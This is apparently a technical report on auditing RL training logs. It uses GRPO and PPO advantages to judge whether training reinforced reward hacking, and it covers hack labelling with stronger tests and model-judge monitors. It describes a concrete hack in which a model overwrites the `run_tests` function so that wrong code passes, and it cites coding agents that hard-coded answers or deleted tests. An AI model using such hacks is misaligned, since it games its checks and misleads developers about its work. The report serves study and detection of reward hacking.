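# Using advantages to judge whether reinforcement learning strengthened a reward hack

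## Reward, baseline and advantage in policy-gradient training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grading program or a second model scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of language models use it after pretraining, especially for programming and mathematics, where a quick automatic check can supply the score. These checks don't catch everything, so a model can learn to pass them without doing the task, which is usually called reward hacking.

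Commonly used policy-gradient algorithms weight each attempt by its score minus a reference value. This difference can be zero or negative even for an attempt that scored very well. If the record of a training run contains a few thousand high-scoring hacks, training may well have made the model hack more, but an auditor cannot conclude this from the scores alone.

The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A rollout is one complete sampled attempt at a training task. The training grader is the check whose score serves as the reward, such as a set of unit tests. A stronger check takes more resources to run and tests whether the rollout did the intended task. A hack is a rollout that passes the training grader, before any penalty is applied, without doing the intended task.

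In the coding environment from *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (Wong et al., 2026), Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, has to solve programming problems and can overwrite the tests that evaluate its answer. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) reuses the environment and describes the loophole. If the response defines a function named `run_tests`, the grader runs that function instead of the problem's own tests. A response can therefore pass with a wrong solution and a `run_tests` that checks nothing. Passing earns 3.0 and code that compiles earns another 0.5, so a hack gets 3.5, the same as a correct solution, while an honest solution that compiles but fails gets 0.5. Only the problem's real test suite, which serves here as the stronger check, distinguishes the hack from a correct solution. After 80 steps of training with nothing in place to prevent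 hacking, 24.2% of the training rollouts were hacks.

### From reward to update

Policy-gradient methods try to raise the policy's average reward by moving the parameters uphill. For a single prompt, write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y, R(y) for the reward of that response, and θ for the parameters. The average reward is

J(θ) = Σ π(y) R(y), summed over all possible responses y.

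Changing θ changes the probabilities and leaves the rewards alone, so the gradient of J (the direction of steepest increase, written ∇J) is Σ R(y) ∇π(y). Nobody can compute that sum, because the number of possible responses is astronomical. The way round it is an identity from calculus, ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), which turns the sum into an average over responses drawn from the policy itself:

∇J = E[ R(y) ∇log π(y) ].

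This kind of average can be estimated from samples alone, by drawing rollouts, scoring them, multiplying each score by the gradient of that rollout's log-probability, and averaging the results. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the same derivation for rollouts of many steps. The probability of a rollout is the product of the policy's token probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms vanish from the gradient because they do not depend on θ. The method can therefore train a model against a code sandbox without differentiating through the sandbox.

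The vector ∇log π(y) points in the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled response y more likely. The number multiplying it scales the update, and a negative number reverses the direction, making the response less likely.

With raw rewards in front, every rollout in the coding example would get a positive number, the failed solutions included. In practice the algorithm subtracts a baseline b first. The result is the advantage, A = R − b, and the update over a batch of rollouts becomes

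g = Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the prompt and yᵢ the response of rollout i. Li and colleagues give this as the direction in which a batch moves the parameters, to first order and up to positive weights on the individual responses. Positive weights can stretch or shrink a rollout's term but cannot reverse it, so the sign of a rollout's own push comes from its advantage.

Policy-gradient methods have subtracted a baseline from the reward since the early algorithm REINFORCE. Its name is an acronym, perhaps devised after the fact, and Lambert explains that part of it stands for "offset reinforcement", which is the reward minus the baseline. Today's algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the baseline. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples K rollouts for the same prompt and uses their mean reward. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second network alongside the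 policy to predict the reward still to come at each token, and uses that prediction as the baseline.

The loss in a training log is no substitute for reward or advantage. OpenAI's *Intro to Policy Optimization* warns that the loss in a policy-gradient program is useful only because it gives the correct gradient at the current parameters, on data freshly sampled from them. Its value does not track performance, even on average. A falling loss is therefore not evidence that the policy is getting better at the task, nor is it evidence for or against hacking.

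### Why the baseline drops out on average

Subtracting b looks like a substantial change to the update. On average it is no change at all, provided b does not depend on which response the policy sampled. The baseline adds −b ∇log π(y) to each rollout's term, and the average of that over the policy's own responses is

−b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = −b Σ ∇π(y) = −b ∇ Σ π(y) = −b ∇1 = 0.

A baseline introduces no bias into the policy gradient because probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, and the gradient of a constant is zero. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2001) gives this proof and some of its history. Richard Sutton tried out a "reinforcement comparison" term in 1984 and argued that it should speed up learning. Ronald Williams then proved that a baseline introduces no bias, but found no grounds for preferring one baseline to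 another. Later work compared baselines by noise, because the choice of baseline changes how far single updates scatter around their average but not the average itself. For long-running tasks, Weaver and Tao prove that as the algorithm discounts future rewards less and less, the constant baseline with the least scatter approaches the long-run average reward.

GRPO slightly violates the requirement that the baseline be independent of the rollout being scored, because each rollout's reward is included in the group mean subtracted from it. Lambert calculates the effect for the version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean. With K rollouts per prompt, the resulting advantage is exactly (K − 1)/K times the advantage obtained by subtracting the mean reward of the other rollouts, a baseline that does meet the requirement. With 16 rollouts per prompt, the expected gradient therefore has the same direction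 but is one-sixteenth shorter.

### One sample's sign and the average update

The expected update is the same for every baseline, even though the baseline determines whether a given rollout's term pushes that rollout's probability up or down. An example with two actions is enough to show how both can be true.

In the coding environment, overwriting the test function earns a reward of 3.5, and submitting an honest solution that compiles but fails earns 0.5. In a simplified example, the policy does one or the other on some prompt, each with probability one half, and a single parameter θ controls the choice, with higher θ making the hack more likely. If the probability of the hack is a logistic function of θ, as is usual, the gradient of the log-probability is +½ for the hack and −½ for the honest failure. Multiplying this gradient by the advantage gives the update from one sample, and a positive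 update always makes hacking more likely.

| Baseline | Update if the policy samples the hack | Update if the policy samples the honest failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | +1.75, hack goes up | −0.25, failure goes up | +0.75 |
| 2 (the mean reward) | +0.75, hack goes up | +0.75, failure goes down | +0.75 |
| 4 | −0.25, hack goes down | +1.75, failure goes down | +0.75 |

With no baseline, sampling either action makes it more likely, since both rewards are positive. With the mean reward as the baseline, only the action with the higher reward becomes more likely when sampled. With a baseline of 4, sampling either action makes it less likely, so each sampled hack immediately reduces the probability of hacking. The average update is still +0.75 in favour of the hack in all three rows.

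The rows agree because the two probabilities must sum to one, so lowering the probability of the honest failure raises the probability of the hack. In the last row, the policy's move towards hacking comes entirely from samples in which it did not hack. The baseline's contributions also cancel when the probabilities are unequal. If the hack has probability p, the baseline contributes −b(1 − p) in each sample where the hack occurs, a fraction p of them, and +bp in each of the remaining fraction 1 − p. The baseline makes many small contributions through the common action and a few large ones through the rare action, and the totals cancel.

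Suppose the policy keeps a separate adjustable score for every response and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax (exponentiate, then normalize). The expected gradient for the score of response y is then π(y) × (R(y) − J), where J is the policy's current average reward. The baseline b does not appear in this formula, so the expected update compares each reward with the mean whether or not the mean is subtracted as a baseline. Subtracting the mean makes each sample agree with the expected update, so that sampling a response pushes its score up exactly if the expected update raises that score. Other baselines give the same expected update, but some of the time a sample pushes the response's score in the opposite direction.

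The sign of an advantage is therefore easiest to interpret when the baseline is the mean reward or a good estimate of it, but the interpretation can still be wrong. A language model's responses share parameters rather than each having a separate score, so raising the probability of one also changes the probabilities of many others. Each batch is also a finite sample. If the policy in the table happens to produce only hacks in a batch, baselines of 0 and 4 push it in opposite directions.

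### What the baseline changes anyway

The next batch comes from the updated policy, so these deviations may not average out. The standard account was long that a baseline's only effect is to reduce the variance of the updates. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested this account in *Beyond variance reduction* by holding the variance fixed.

The baselines of 0 and 4 in the table above are a pair of the kind they used. A baseline of 2 gives zero variance there, because both samples yield the same update. Variance depends on the squared distance from that value, so baselines of 0 and 4 are equally noisy. Over time, however, a baseline of 0 makes the policy more likely to repeat whatever it just did, while a baseline of 4 makes it less likely to.

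Chung and colleagues call these committal and non-committal behaviour. Their main illustration is a three-armed bandit, a one-step problem with three actions, whose rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0. The initial policy gives the best action a probability below 1% and the worst one nearly 90%. They train it with natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step by how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities and so takes very large steps on rare actions. They compare the minimum-variance baseline plus ½ with the same baseline minus ½, over fifteen runs each. With the higher baseline, every run ends at the best action, though sometimes slowly. With the lower one, the policy quickly becomes almost deterministic, and some runs settle on the action with reward 0.7. Some runs also settle on that action with the minimum-variance baseline itself. The paper proves that, for this bandit,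 the minimum-variance baseline can lead to the wrong action with positive probability, while a higher-variance baseline placed between the best and second-best rewards leads to the right one with probability 1.

If the baseline is below 0.7, sampling the second-best action raises its probability, so the action is more likely to be sampled again and its probability rises further. In a two-action version with a baseline of −1, the share of 100 runs that ended on the worse action rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size increased. A small four-room gridworld, where the agent must walk past two poorer goals to reach the best one, showed the same pattern. With the lowest baseline, the agent ended up with a policy that reached no goal within the time limit.

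*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, explains why a baseline helps natural policy gradient. Mei and colleagues show that the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without a baseline, so the benefit cannot come from lower variance. Using the policy's average reward as the baseline helps because it makes the policy commit less at each step. This keeps the best action's probability from vanishing, and with suitable step sizes the policy then converges to that action with probability 1.

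It is hard to say how much of this carries over to language models. Natural policy gradient is more prone to the problem than the plain version, which Chung and colleagues prove eventually converges in the two-action case, although in practice they still saw runs stay stuck for a long time. PPO and GRPO differ from both, and they do not normally run with a baseline far below every reward, which is where the worst failures occur. None of these bandits contains the situation that matters most for hacking, where a hack and a correct solution earn the same reward and the training grader gives no reason to prefer either. The committal loop suggests that luck in the early samples could then strongly affect which of the two the policy learns, especially under a low baseline, but that is an extrapolation. Baseline invariance applies only to the expected gradient at one fixed policy, so it does not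 imply that two runs with the same rewards and different baselines will end up hacking equally often.

### Reward and reinforcement in alignment writing

AI alignment researchers reached a related distinction through the worry that a capable model trained on reward would come to want reward, and might, for instance, seize control of whatever issues it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objected that this misreads what reward does in training. He wrote that many practitioners treat reward as a statement of how good an outcome is, but that it is usually better to see it as a reinforcement schedule, which strengthens whatever computations were active when the reward arrived. He described this as "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". For example, rewarding a model for picking up trash strengthens its routines for recognizing trash and putting it away, but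 does not necessarily make the model value the reward signal.

The pseudonymous writer gwern disagreed, arguing in reply that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A later forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, starts from this exchange and asks which algorithms have this property and how narrow the class of exceptions is. Much of the disagreement seems to arise because the two sides have different algorithms in mind.

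We can judge whether training reinforced a behavior without settling what goals the trained model has, but we need to know the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline. The metaphor of reward as a chisel leaves out the baseline. The policy-gradient update is multiplied by the advantage, so a rollout with a reward of 3.5 contributes nothing to the update when the baseline is also 3.5. If the baseline were higher, only a larger reward would reinforce the behavior. Li and colleagues make the same observation about hacks under GRPO, where a rollout's advantage depends on the other rollouts in its group, so the same hack can move the policy strongly, weakly or not at all.

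Even the advantage describes only one rollout's own term in the update, and that term can push in the opposite direction from the expected update as a whole. In the table, with no baseline, each sampled honest failure's own term raises its probability, but the expected update makes honest failures rarer. The reverse happens to the hack with a baseline of 4, where each sampled hack's own term lowers its probability but the expected update makes hacking more common. This report therefore calls a rollout *upweighted* if its own term raises its probability, which to first order means that its advantage is positive, and *downweighted* if its own term lowers it. A behaviour, such as overwriting the test function, is *reinforced* if the training update made the policy more likely to show it. *Rewarded* means only that the training grader gave a high score. An auditor can read rewards off the grader's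 output and use them with the baseline to work out which rollouts were upweighted. Reinforcement is a change in the policy from before to after the update, and it depends on every other rollout in the batch and on the parameters the rollouts share.

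## Labelling the hacks and recovering the training record

To find out whether training upweighted a hack, an auditor needs the numbers that went into the update and a label for each rollout as a hack or not. The developer's logs can supply the numbers, but even complete logs are not enough to determine the labels.

### What the record must contain

| Record | Wrong verdict without it |
|---|---|
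| Final reward of each rollout, after every penalty and bonus | The auditor uses the grader's raw score and calls a penalized hack upweighted. |
| Final rewards of every rollout in the group | The auditor has no baseline and calls a high-scoring hack upweighted, even if its whole group scored the same and its advantage was zero. |
| Value estimates, if a critic (PPO's second network) supplied the baseline | The auditor substitutes an average reward and calls a hack upweighted, although the critic had predicted a higher reward than the hack received. |
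| Log-probability of each token under the old policy (which sampled it) and the new one (during the update) | The auditor cannot tell how far the token's probability had already moved, and counts a push that PPO or GRPO had cut off by clipping. |
| Filtering and clipping records | The auditor counts hacks from groups that the developer dropped before the update. |
| Checkpoints from before and after the update | The auditor can show only that hacks were upweighted, and reports that the behavior was reinforced. |

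The final reward matters most when the developer penalized hacks. In some runs, Li and colleagues replaced a caught hack's reward of 3.5 with −2.5. Without rescaling, each hack's advantage in a group of four caught hacks and twelve honest failures is +2.25 if we use the grader's score and −2.25 if we use the final reward.

Filtering is easier to overlook. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) describes a setup that excludes rollouts when an infrastructure failure prevents grading, gives confirmed hacks a reward of 0, and keeps only groups that contain both successes and failures. Suppose two of eight rollouts are excluded because of infrastructure failures and the other six pass with a reward of 1. The baseline is the mean over those six, so every advantage is zero, and the filter drops the group because it contains no failures. An auditor who counts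 the two excluded rollouts as failures gets a mean of 0.75 and an advantage of +0.25 for each pass, even though the group was not used in the update.

### Why the record cannot label the hacks

Since an unpenalized hack in the coding environment earns as much as a correct solution, the two have the same advantage within one group. No arithmetic on the rewards can separate them. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the rest of the training record doesn't help either. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on automatic checks.)

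In their model, the grader gives each response a verdict R, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. A hidden rule c is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not, and a hack is a response with R = 1 and c = 0. They assume that the grader never rejects a correct response, so c ≤ R. Any rule that satisfies this inequality is compatible with the grader's verdicts. They deliberately make the record generous by including all the prompts, responses and verdicts, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. It holds no information about correctness beyond the verdicts.

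Proposition 4.1 shows that a detector that uses only the training record cannot tell whether hacks exist. The argument compares two worlds with the same grader, one where every accepted response is correct and one where some are hacks. A training run in each world starts from the same parameters and uses the same random choices. Both runs draw the same prompt, sample the same response and receive the same verdict, so they make the same update. By induction, their records are identical at every step, and the detector must raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither. If the detector or the training is random, the detector's detection rate in the world with hacks equals its false-alarm rate in the world without them.

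Knowing that hacks exist is not enough to find them (Proposition 4.2). Suppose the policy produces both correct responses and hacks under a rule c₁, and define c₂ = R − c₁. Under c₂, every hack becomes correct and every correct response becomes a hack. Hacks exist under both rules and the training record is the same, so any label a monitor gives an accepted response is right under one rule and wrong under the other. The monitor's error probabilities under the two rules add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time under at least one of them.

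Proposition 4.3 uses the same swap to show that no correction to training computed from the record alone is guaranteed to make hacks less likely without also making correct responses less likely. Such a correction produces the same update in both worlds, so if it makes hacks less likely in one, it makes correct responses less likely in the other. This result covers the common penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference policy. The penalty limits the size of the change but not its direction, so a developer cannot cite it as a guarantee that training reduced hacking.

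These results limit what can be guaranteed, and they depend on some assumptions, including that the grader stays fixed. If the developer adds tests halfway through, running old responses against the new tests gives information that the original verdicts did not contain. Allowing the grader to reject some correct responses doesn't remove these limits, since that only adds possible worlds to the ones in the proofs. The condition Moya and colleagues derive for the share of hacks to grow assumes idealized continuous training, but the argument about identical records also works for ordinary training steps.

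In practice, the most important assumption is that any rule compatible with the grader might be the true one. This includes a rule under which a wrong program with a `run_tests` that checks nothing counts as a correct solution to a programming problem. Someone who reads the response next to the problem statement can dismiss that rule. Moya and colleagues accept that knowledge of what the task requires can exclude some of the possible worlds, and that the impossibility argument no longer applies if it excludes the ones used in the proofs. The reader adds knowledge of the task to a record that already contained the transcript. How much that knowledge helps an auditor is an empirical question.

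### Labels from tests

The most direct way to label hacks is to run a stronger check on every rollout that passed the training grader. Li and colleagues did this for measurement in the coding environment and in a second environment, Countdown-Code. There, the model has to write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target value, and it can cheat by rewriting the target, so the check compared the expression with the original numbers and target. Li and colleagues assume that these checks are reliable, and note that training a policy against a check with blind spots would push the policy towards those blind spots.

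Even a perfect test of correctness misses responses that solve the problem but also define their own `run_tests`. In the coding runs where Li and colleagues penalized hacks only in randomly chosen groups, hacks made up 36–52% of rollouts in the last ten steps, but 84–95% of responses defined their own tests. An auditor should therefore label hacks separately from hack attempts, which are rollouts that contain the hacking behavior, whatever the result. A correct solution that also overwrites the tests is a hack attempt with full reward, and upweighting it can make overwriting more common.

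In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) measured the errors of using held-out tests, which the agent never sees, to detect hacks. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems, hid up to ten test cases per problem, and let the agents edit the files containing the visible tests. On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, the paper's percentages imply that nine submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Human reviewers judged four of these to be legitimate attempts, which typically failed because the program was too slow or missed an edge case. Two were hacks with hard-coded answers, and three were heuristics, meaning programs that work on many inputs without solving the general problem. Three more heuristics passed all the hidden tests.

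Simply detecting file edits also produced false alarms. Gemini CLI deleted the test script in six cases, apparently to tidy up, but all six solutions were correct. Some submissions with hard-coded answers failed even the visible tests. These are hack attempts, not hacks, and a search restricted to high-scoring rollouts would miss them.

The measured hack rate can depend as much on the definition of a hack as on the detector. Claude Code hard-coded answers in 2.1% of its submissions to these problems and used heuristics in 20.7%, though most of the heuristics failed the visible tests. Gabor and colleagues count heuristics as misaligned behavior but not as reward hacking. This report counts a heuristic as a hack if it passes the grader, so hack rates under the two definitions are not comparable.

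### Labels from model judges

A language model can read far more transcripts than people can. This worked well in EvilGenie, where GPT-5 was given the problem and the final solution file. On the unambiguous problems, it wrongly flagged one submission and missed no known hacks. But the test set contained only 12 hacks among 308 submissions, and the reviewers mostly checked submissions that some detector had flagged. They assumed the rest were legitimate, so a hack that every detector missed would not count as a miss for GPT-5.

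Model judges did much worse on TRACE, a benchmark from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, ICML 2026). It has 517 coding transcripts, 249 of them benign, with an average of 26 turns each. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one transcript at a time and 63% when it saw them in clusters. The paper sometimes describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected, but the metric is macro F1, which averages F1 over the hacked and benign classes. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of actual cases found), so an auditor cannot use 63% as a recall rate. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged single transcripts, it had perfect precision and very poor recall, so its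 flags were trustworthy, but the absence of a flag was only weak evidence that a transcript was benign.

Clusters probably help because a judge can compare a suspicious transcript with ordinary ones. Deshpande and colleagues modelled them on GRPO's groups, so an auditor with a GRPO log can use the logged groups as clusters. The judges were better at naming the type of hack when 90% of a cluster was benign than when only 25% was, which suggests that clusters would help less late in a run, once most transcripts in a group contain hacks. The judges were also much better at recognizing tampered tests than hacks that depend on context or intent. Some did not flag a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the result, or because the agent had been open about what it did.

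Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. The three best judges on TRACE agreed on 90.9% of verdicts while all scoring poorly, so a majority vote among them would keep most of their shared errors. Human labels are also inexact. The engineers' agreement on whether a transcript contained a hack was 0.776 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

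*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) introduces an unrelated detection method, also called TRACE, for hacks that the model's written reasoning does not mention. It uses the amount of reasoning effort as the signal, and may help where a judge finds nothing suspicious in the text.

### Finding when hacking began

A training run may contain millions of rollouts, so it helps to know where to start labelling. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built an environment called CHERRL to test whether a detector can find the onset of hacking from logs. A model judge scores each answer for quality, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has some irrelevant feature, such as praising itself. The policy trains on the sum, while the researchers keep the two parts separate. They date the onset to the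 first step where the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature both pass their thresholds, and they repeat this for twelve pairs of thresholds. Hacking began in six of their eight runs, at steps ranging from 68 to 478.

The detectors saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The best one, an agent that could compare early and late answers and run its own analyses, found hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of when the hacking began was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which judged a fixed sample of steps one at a time, each missed three of the six runs. Only one of these monitors could see the scores, and it did no better than the other. This fits the result of Moya and colleagues, because the agent got its useful information from reading the answers and knowing that self-praise does not make an answer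 better.

All six runs in this comparison contained hacking, so it can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate on clean runs. Hacking can also emerge gradually, which makes the measured onset depend on the thresholds chosen. In one run, the twelve threshold pairs put the onset anywhere from step 301 to step 443. Five of the authors independently rated how visible the feature was in 120 answers, without knowing the training step. They all agreed on 85 answers, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring levels. Even the lowest threshold requires the feature in 15% of high-scoring answers, so training may have been upweighting hacks for some time before the measured onset. An auditor should therefore start labelling well before that step.

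### How false flags distort an average advantage

Even a judge with a low false-positive rate can give the wrong sign when hacking is rare. For example, in a batch of 10,000 rollouts, exactly half of every group might solve the task and earn 1. The rest earn 0, including the hacks, because the developer caught them and set their reward to 0. The baseline is then 0.5 in every group, so each correct solution has an advantage of +0.5 and each hack has an advantage of −0.5.

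The auditor does not have the developer's labels, so they run a judge on every rollout that passed the original grader. Suppose the judge flags 90% of the hacks and 3.5% of the correct solutions, which is the share of benign transcripts that judges unanimously flagged on TRACE. The judge then wrongly flags 175 of the 5,000 correct solutions, however many hacks there are.

| Hacks in the batch | Hacks flagged | Correct solutions flagged | Average advantage of flagged rollouts | True average for hacks |
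|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 175 | −0.34 | −0.50 |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 175 | +0.16 | −0.50 |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 175 | +0.45 | −0.50 |

At a hack rate of 1%, the auditor would report that training upweighted the hacks, even though it downweighted every one. The average over flagged rollouts is w × (average for hacks) + (1 − w) × (average for false flags), where w is the judge's precision on this batch. As hacks become rarer, w falls towards zero and the overall average approaches the average for false flags, which are correct solutions.

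Without the penalty, hacks and correct solutions in the same group would have the same advantage, so confusing them would not distort this average. The average would still be wrong if the hacks were concentrated on hard prompts and the false flags came from easy ones, because each passing rollout has a larger advantage when few rollouts pass.

The auditor can correct the estimate by having people check a random sample of the flagged rollouts. In the middle row, they would find that about 34% of the flags are right and that the false ones have an average advantage of +0.5. Solving the formula for the hacks' average advantage then gives −0.5. The hacks the judge missed may have different advantages from the ones it caught, so people also need to check a random sample of the unflagged passes. At a hack rate of 0.1%, that sample would have to be very large, because only one hack is left among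 almost 5,000 unflagged passes.

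## Scoring a rewarded hack against its group in GRPO

Once an auditor has labelled the hacks and recovered the final rewards, they can calculate a hack's advantage in GRPO from the rewards of its own group. The usual formula for rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where rᵢ is the rollout's reward, r̄ is the mean reward of the K rollouts in the group, σ is the standard deviation of those rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage. The sign depends only on whether the reward is above or below the group mean, because the denominator is never negative.

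To apply the formula to a log, the auditor should:

1. Collect the final rewards of every rollout that the trainer kept in the hack's group.
2. Calculate their mean and standard deviation, with the same divisor (K or K − 1) as the training code.
3. Subtract the mean from the hack's reward, and divide by the standard deviation plus ε.
4. Check that the group's advantages sum to zero and match the logged ones, if the developer logged any.

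The divisor varies between codebases. Li and colleagues use K − 1, with an ε of 10⁻⁶ in the coding environment and 10⁻⁴ in Countdown-Code. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2026) uses K, which makes every advantage about 3% larger in a group of 16 and 41% larger in a group of two. Li and colleagues also prove that dividing by K − 1 limits the size of any advantage to (K − 1)/√K, whatever the rewards are. For 16 rollouts the limit is 3.75, or 3.87 when dividing by K. If a log contains a larger value, the trainer must have changed the advantages in some other way.

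### A hack among k passes

Suppose the grader gives reward a to the k rollouts that pass and a lower reward b to the other K − k. The group mean is b + (a − b)k/K, so each pass is above it by (a − b)(K − k)/K and each failure is below it by (a − b)k/K. Squaring these deviations, adding them up over the group and dividing by K − 1 gives the variance

σ² = (a − b)² k(K − k) / (K(K − 1)).

Dividing a pass's deviation by σ, and ignoring ε, gives Li and colleagues' formula for the advantage of a pass:

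A = √( (K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk) ).

The rewards a and b have cancelled, so a hack that earns 3.5 alongside failures that earn 0.5 has the same advantage as one that earns 1 alongside failures that earn 0. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the equivalent result for rewards of +1 and −1, with K as the divisor, where the advantage of a pass is the square root of the ratio of failures to passes. Raising the reward for passing therefore doesn't reinforce a hack more strongly in such a group.

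For a group of 16, the formula gives these values:

| Passes (k) | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Sum over the passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.75 | −0.25 | 3.75 |
| 4 | +1.68 | −0.56 | 6.71 |
| 8 | +0.97 | −0.97 | 7.75 |
| 12 | +0.56 | −1.68 | 6.71 |
| 15 | +0.25 | −3.75 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 0 | no failures | 0 |

A lone hack among 15 failures gets the largest possible push, 15 times that of a hack in a group with a single failure. But eight hacks in one group get more than twice as much in total as the lone hack. An auditor can find the individual rollouts that training upweighted most by looking in groups with few passes. Finding where most of the push on hacks came from requires adding up the advantages, because groups with many hacks can contribute more even though each hack gets less.

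The formula is exact only when the group has two reward values. The coding environment has a third, because malformed responses earn 0, but this usually has little effect on a hack's advantage. With four hacks at 3.5, six failures at 0.5 and six malformed responses at 0, each hack has an advantage of +1.66, compared with +1.68 if the malformed responses also earned 0.5.

The average advantage of hacks tends to fall as hacking spreads, because more of the hacks are in groups where most rollouts pass. In coding runs where Li and colleagues gave caught hacks the same reward as honest failures, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%. An uncaught hack in such a group has an advantage of at most +0.56, as shown in the table. The average can therefore fall while training is still making the policy hack more.

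### Rewarded hacks with zero or negative advantages

If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls the prompts that produce such groups zero-variance prompts, and some developers drop these groups before the update. When all sixteen rollouts in a group earn full reward, a hack's own term in the update is zero, whether the other fifteen are hacks or correct solutions.

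When every response in a group is a hack, the policy may already hack almost every time on that prompt. Hacks could have received large positive advantages in earlier groups for the same prompt, when they were rarer. An auditor who samples only the last steps of a run might find that most hacks had an advantage of zero and wrongly conclude that training never upweighted them.

A group's advantages are all zero only if its rewards are exactly equal. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) warns that a reward function which gives most of a group the same score drives the advantages towards zero, however many of the rollouts were wrong. This holds for the rollouts that share the score, but one with a different score can still get a large advantage. Suppose all 16 rollouts pass, but one hack gets 1.001 instead of 1.000 because of a small bonus for brevity.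 Its advantage is +3.74 if ε is 10⁻⁶, almost what it would get if the other fifteen had failed, and +2.68 if ε is 10⁻⁴. If the log rounds rewards to two decimals, all 16 will look tied and the auditor will calculate an advantage of zero for the hack.

A rewarded hack can also have a negative advantage if the grader gives partial scores. For example, in a group of eight, a hack might score 0.8 while six other rollouts score 1.0 and one scores 0.6. The mean is 0.925 and the standard deviation is 0.149, so the hack's scaled advantage is (0.8 − 0.925) / 0.149 = −0.84. The hack's own term in the update therefore lowers its probability, even though 0.8 is a high score. If the other seven rollouts had all scored 0.6, the same hack would have had an advantage of +2.47.

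With pass/fail rewards and no penalty, a hack that passes has the highest reward in its group, so its advantage is positive or zero.

### What a hack does to the rest of its group

A hack changes the baseline for every other rollout in its group. If all 16 rollouts fail honestly, their advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. If one of them hacks instead, it gets an advantage of +3.75 and each of the 15 honest failures gets −0.25, which adds up to −3.75. The update now lowers the probability of the honest failures, even though they haven't changed, and this can make hacking more likely.

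Rewarded hacks also weaken the reinforcement of correct solutions. In a group with four correct solutions and twelve honest failures, each correct solution has an advantage of +1.68. If four of the failures had been rewarded hacks instead, each correct solution and each hack would have an advantage of +0.97. The total advantage of the correct solutions would fall from 6.71 to 3.87, and the hacks would have the same total.

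Reducing the hack's own advantage afterwards does not correct the advantages of the other rollouts. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a group in which one rollout gets a suspicious high reward and the rest get zero. In its analysis, which divides by the group size K when calculating the standard deviation, each of the other rollouts gets an advantage of −1/√(K − 1), no matter how high the outlier's reward is. For a group of 16, this is −0.26. If the developer then multiplies the outlier's advantage by 0.01, its direct effect on the update almost disappears, but the other fifteen rollouts still get −0.26 each, because the trainer had already used the suspicious reward to calculate the mean.

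Using the weight of 0.01 when calculating the mean and the standard deviation works better, but it still leaves a tenth of each advantage rather than a hundredth, because the advantages shrink with the square root of the weight. Tian and colleagues propose a method that limits the outlier's advantage to the weight itself and the others' to the weight divided by K − 1. A developer's claim to have down-weighted the hacks covers only part of their effect. An auditor can check the advantages of the honest rollouts in those groups to see whether the hacks still moved the baseline.

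### Small groups

The group mean estimates the policy's average reward on the prompt, and with eight or sixteen rollouts the estimate can be poor. Suppose a policy passes the grader on some prompt 5% of the time, always by hacking, and the trainer samples eight rollouts. Only about a third of such groups contain a pass, and their mean is at least 0.125, more than twice the true average of 0.05. In a group with one hack, the hack gets an unscaled advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. Subtracting the true average would have given 0.95 and −0.05.

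*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens in general with pass/fail rewards. Among groups that contain both passes and failures, the average unscaled advantage is too low on prompts with a pass rate below 0.5 and too high on prompts above 0.5. The paper also calculates that, for such groups of up to eight and pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the advantage is too low more than 63% of the time on prompts with a pass rate below 0.5, and more than 78% of the time on prompts below 0.25. Below 0.125 it is always too low, since one pass in eight already puts the group mean above the true average.

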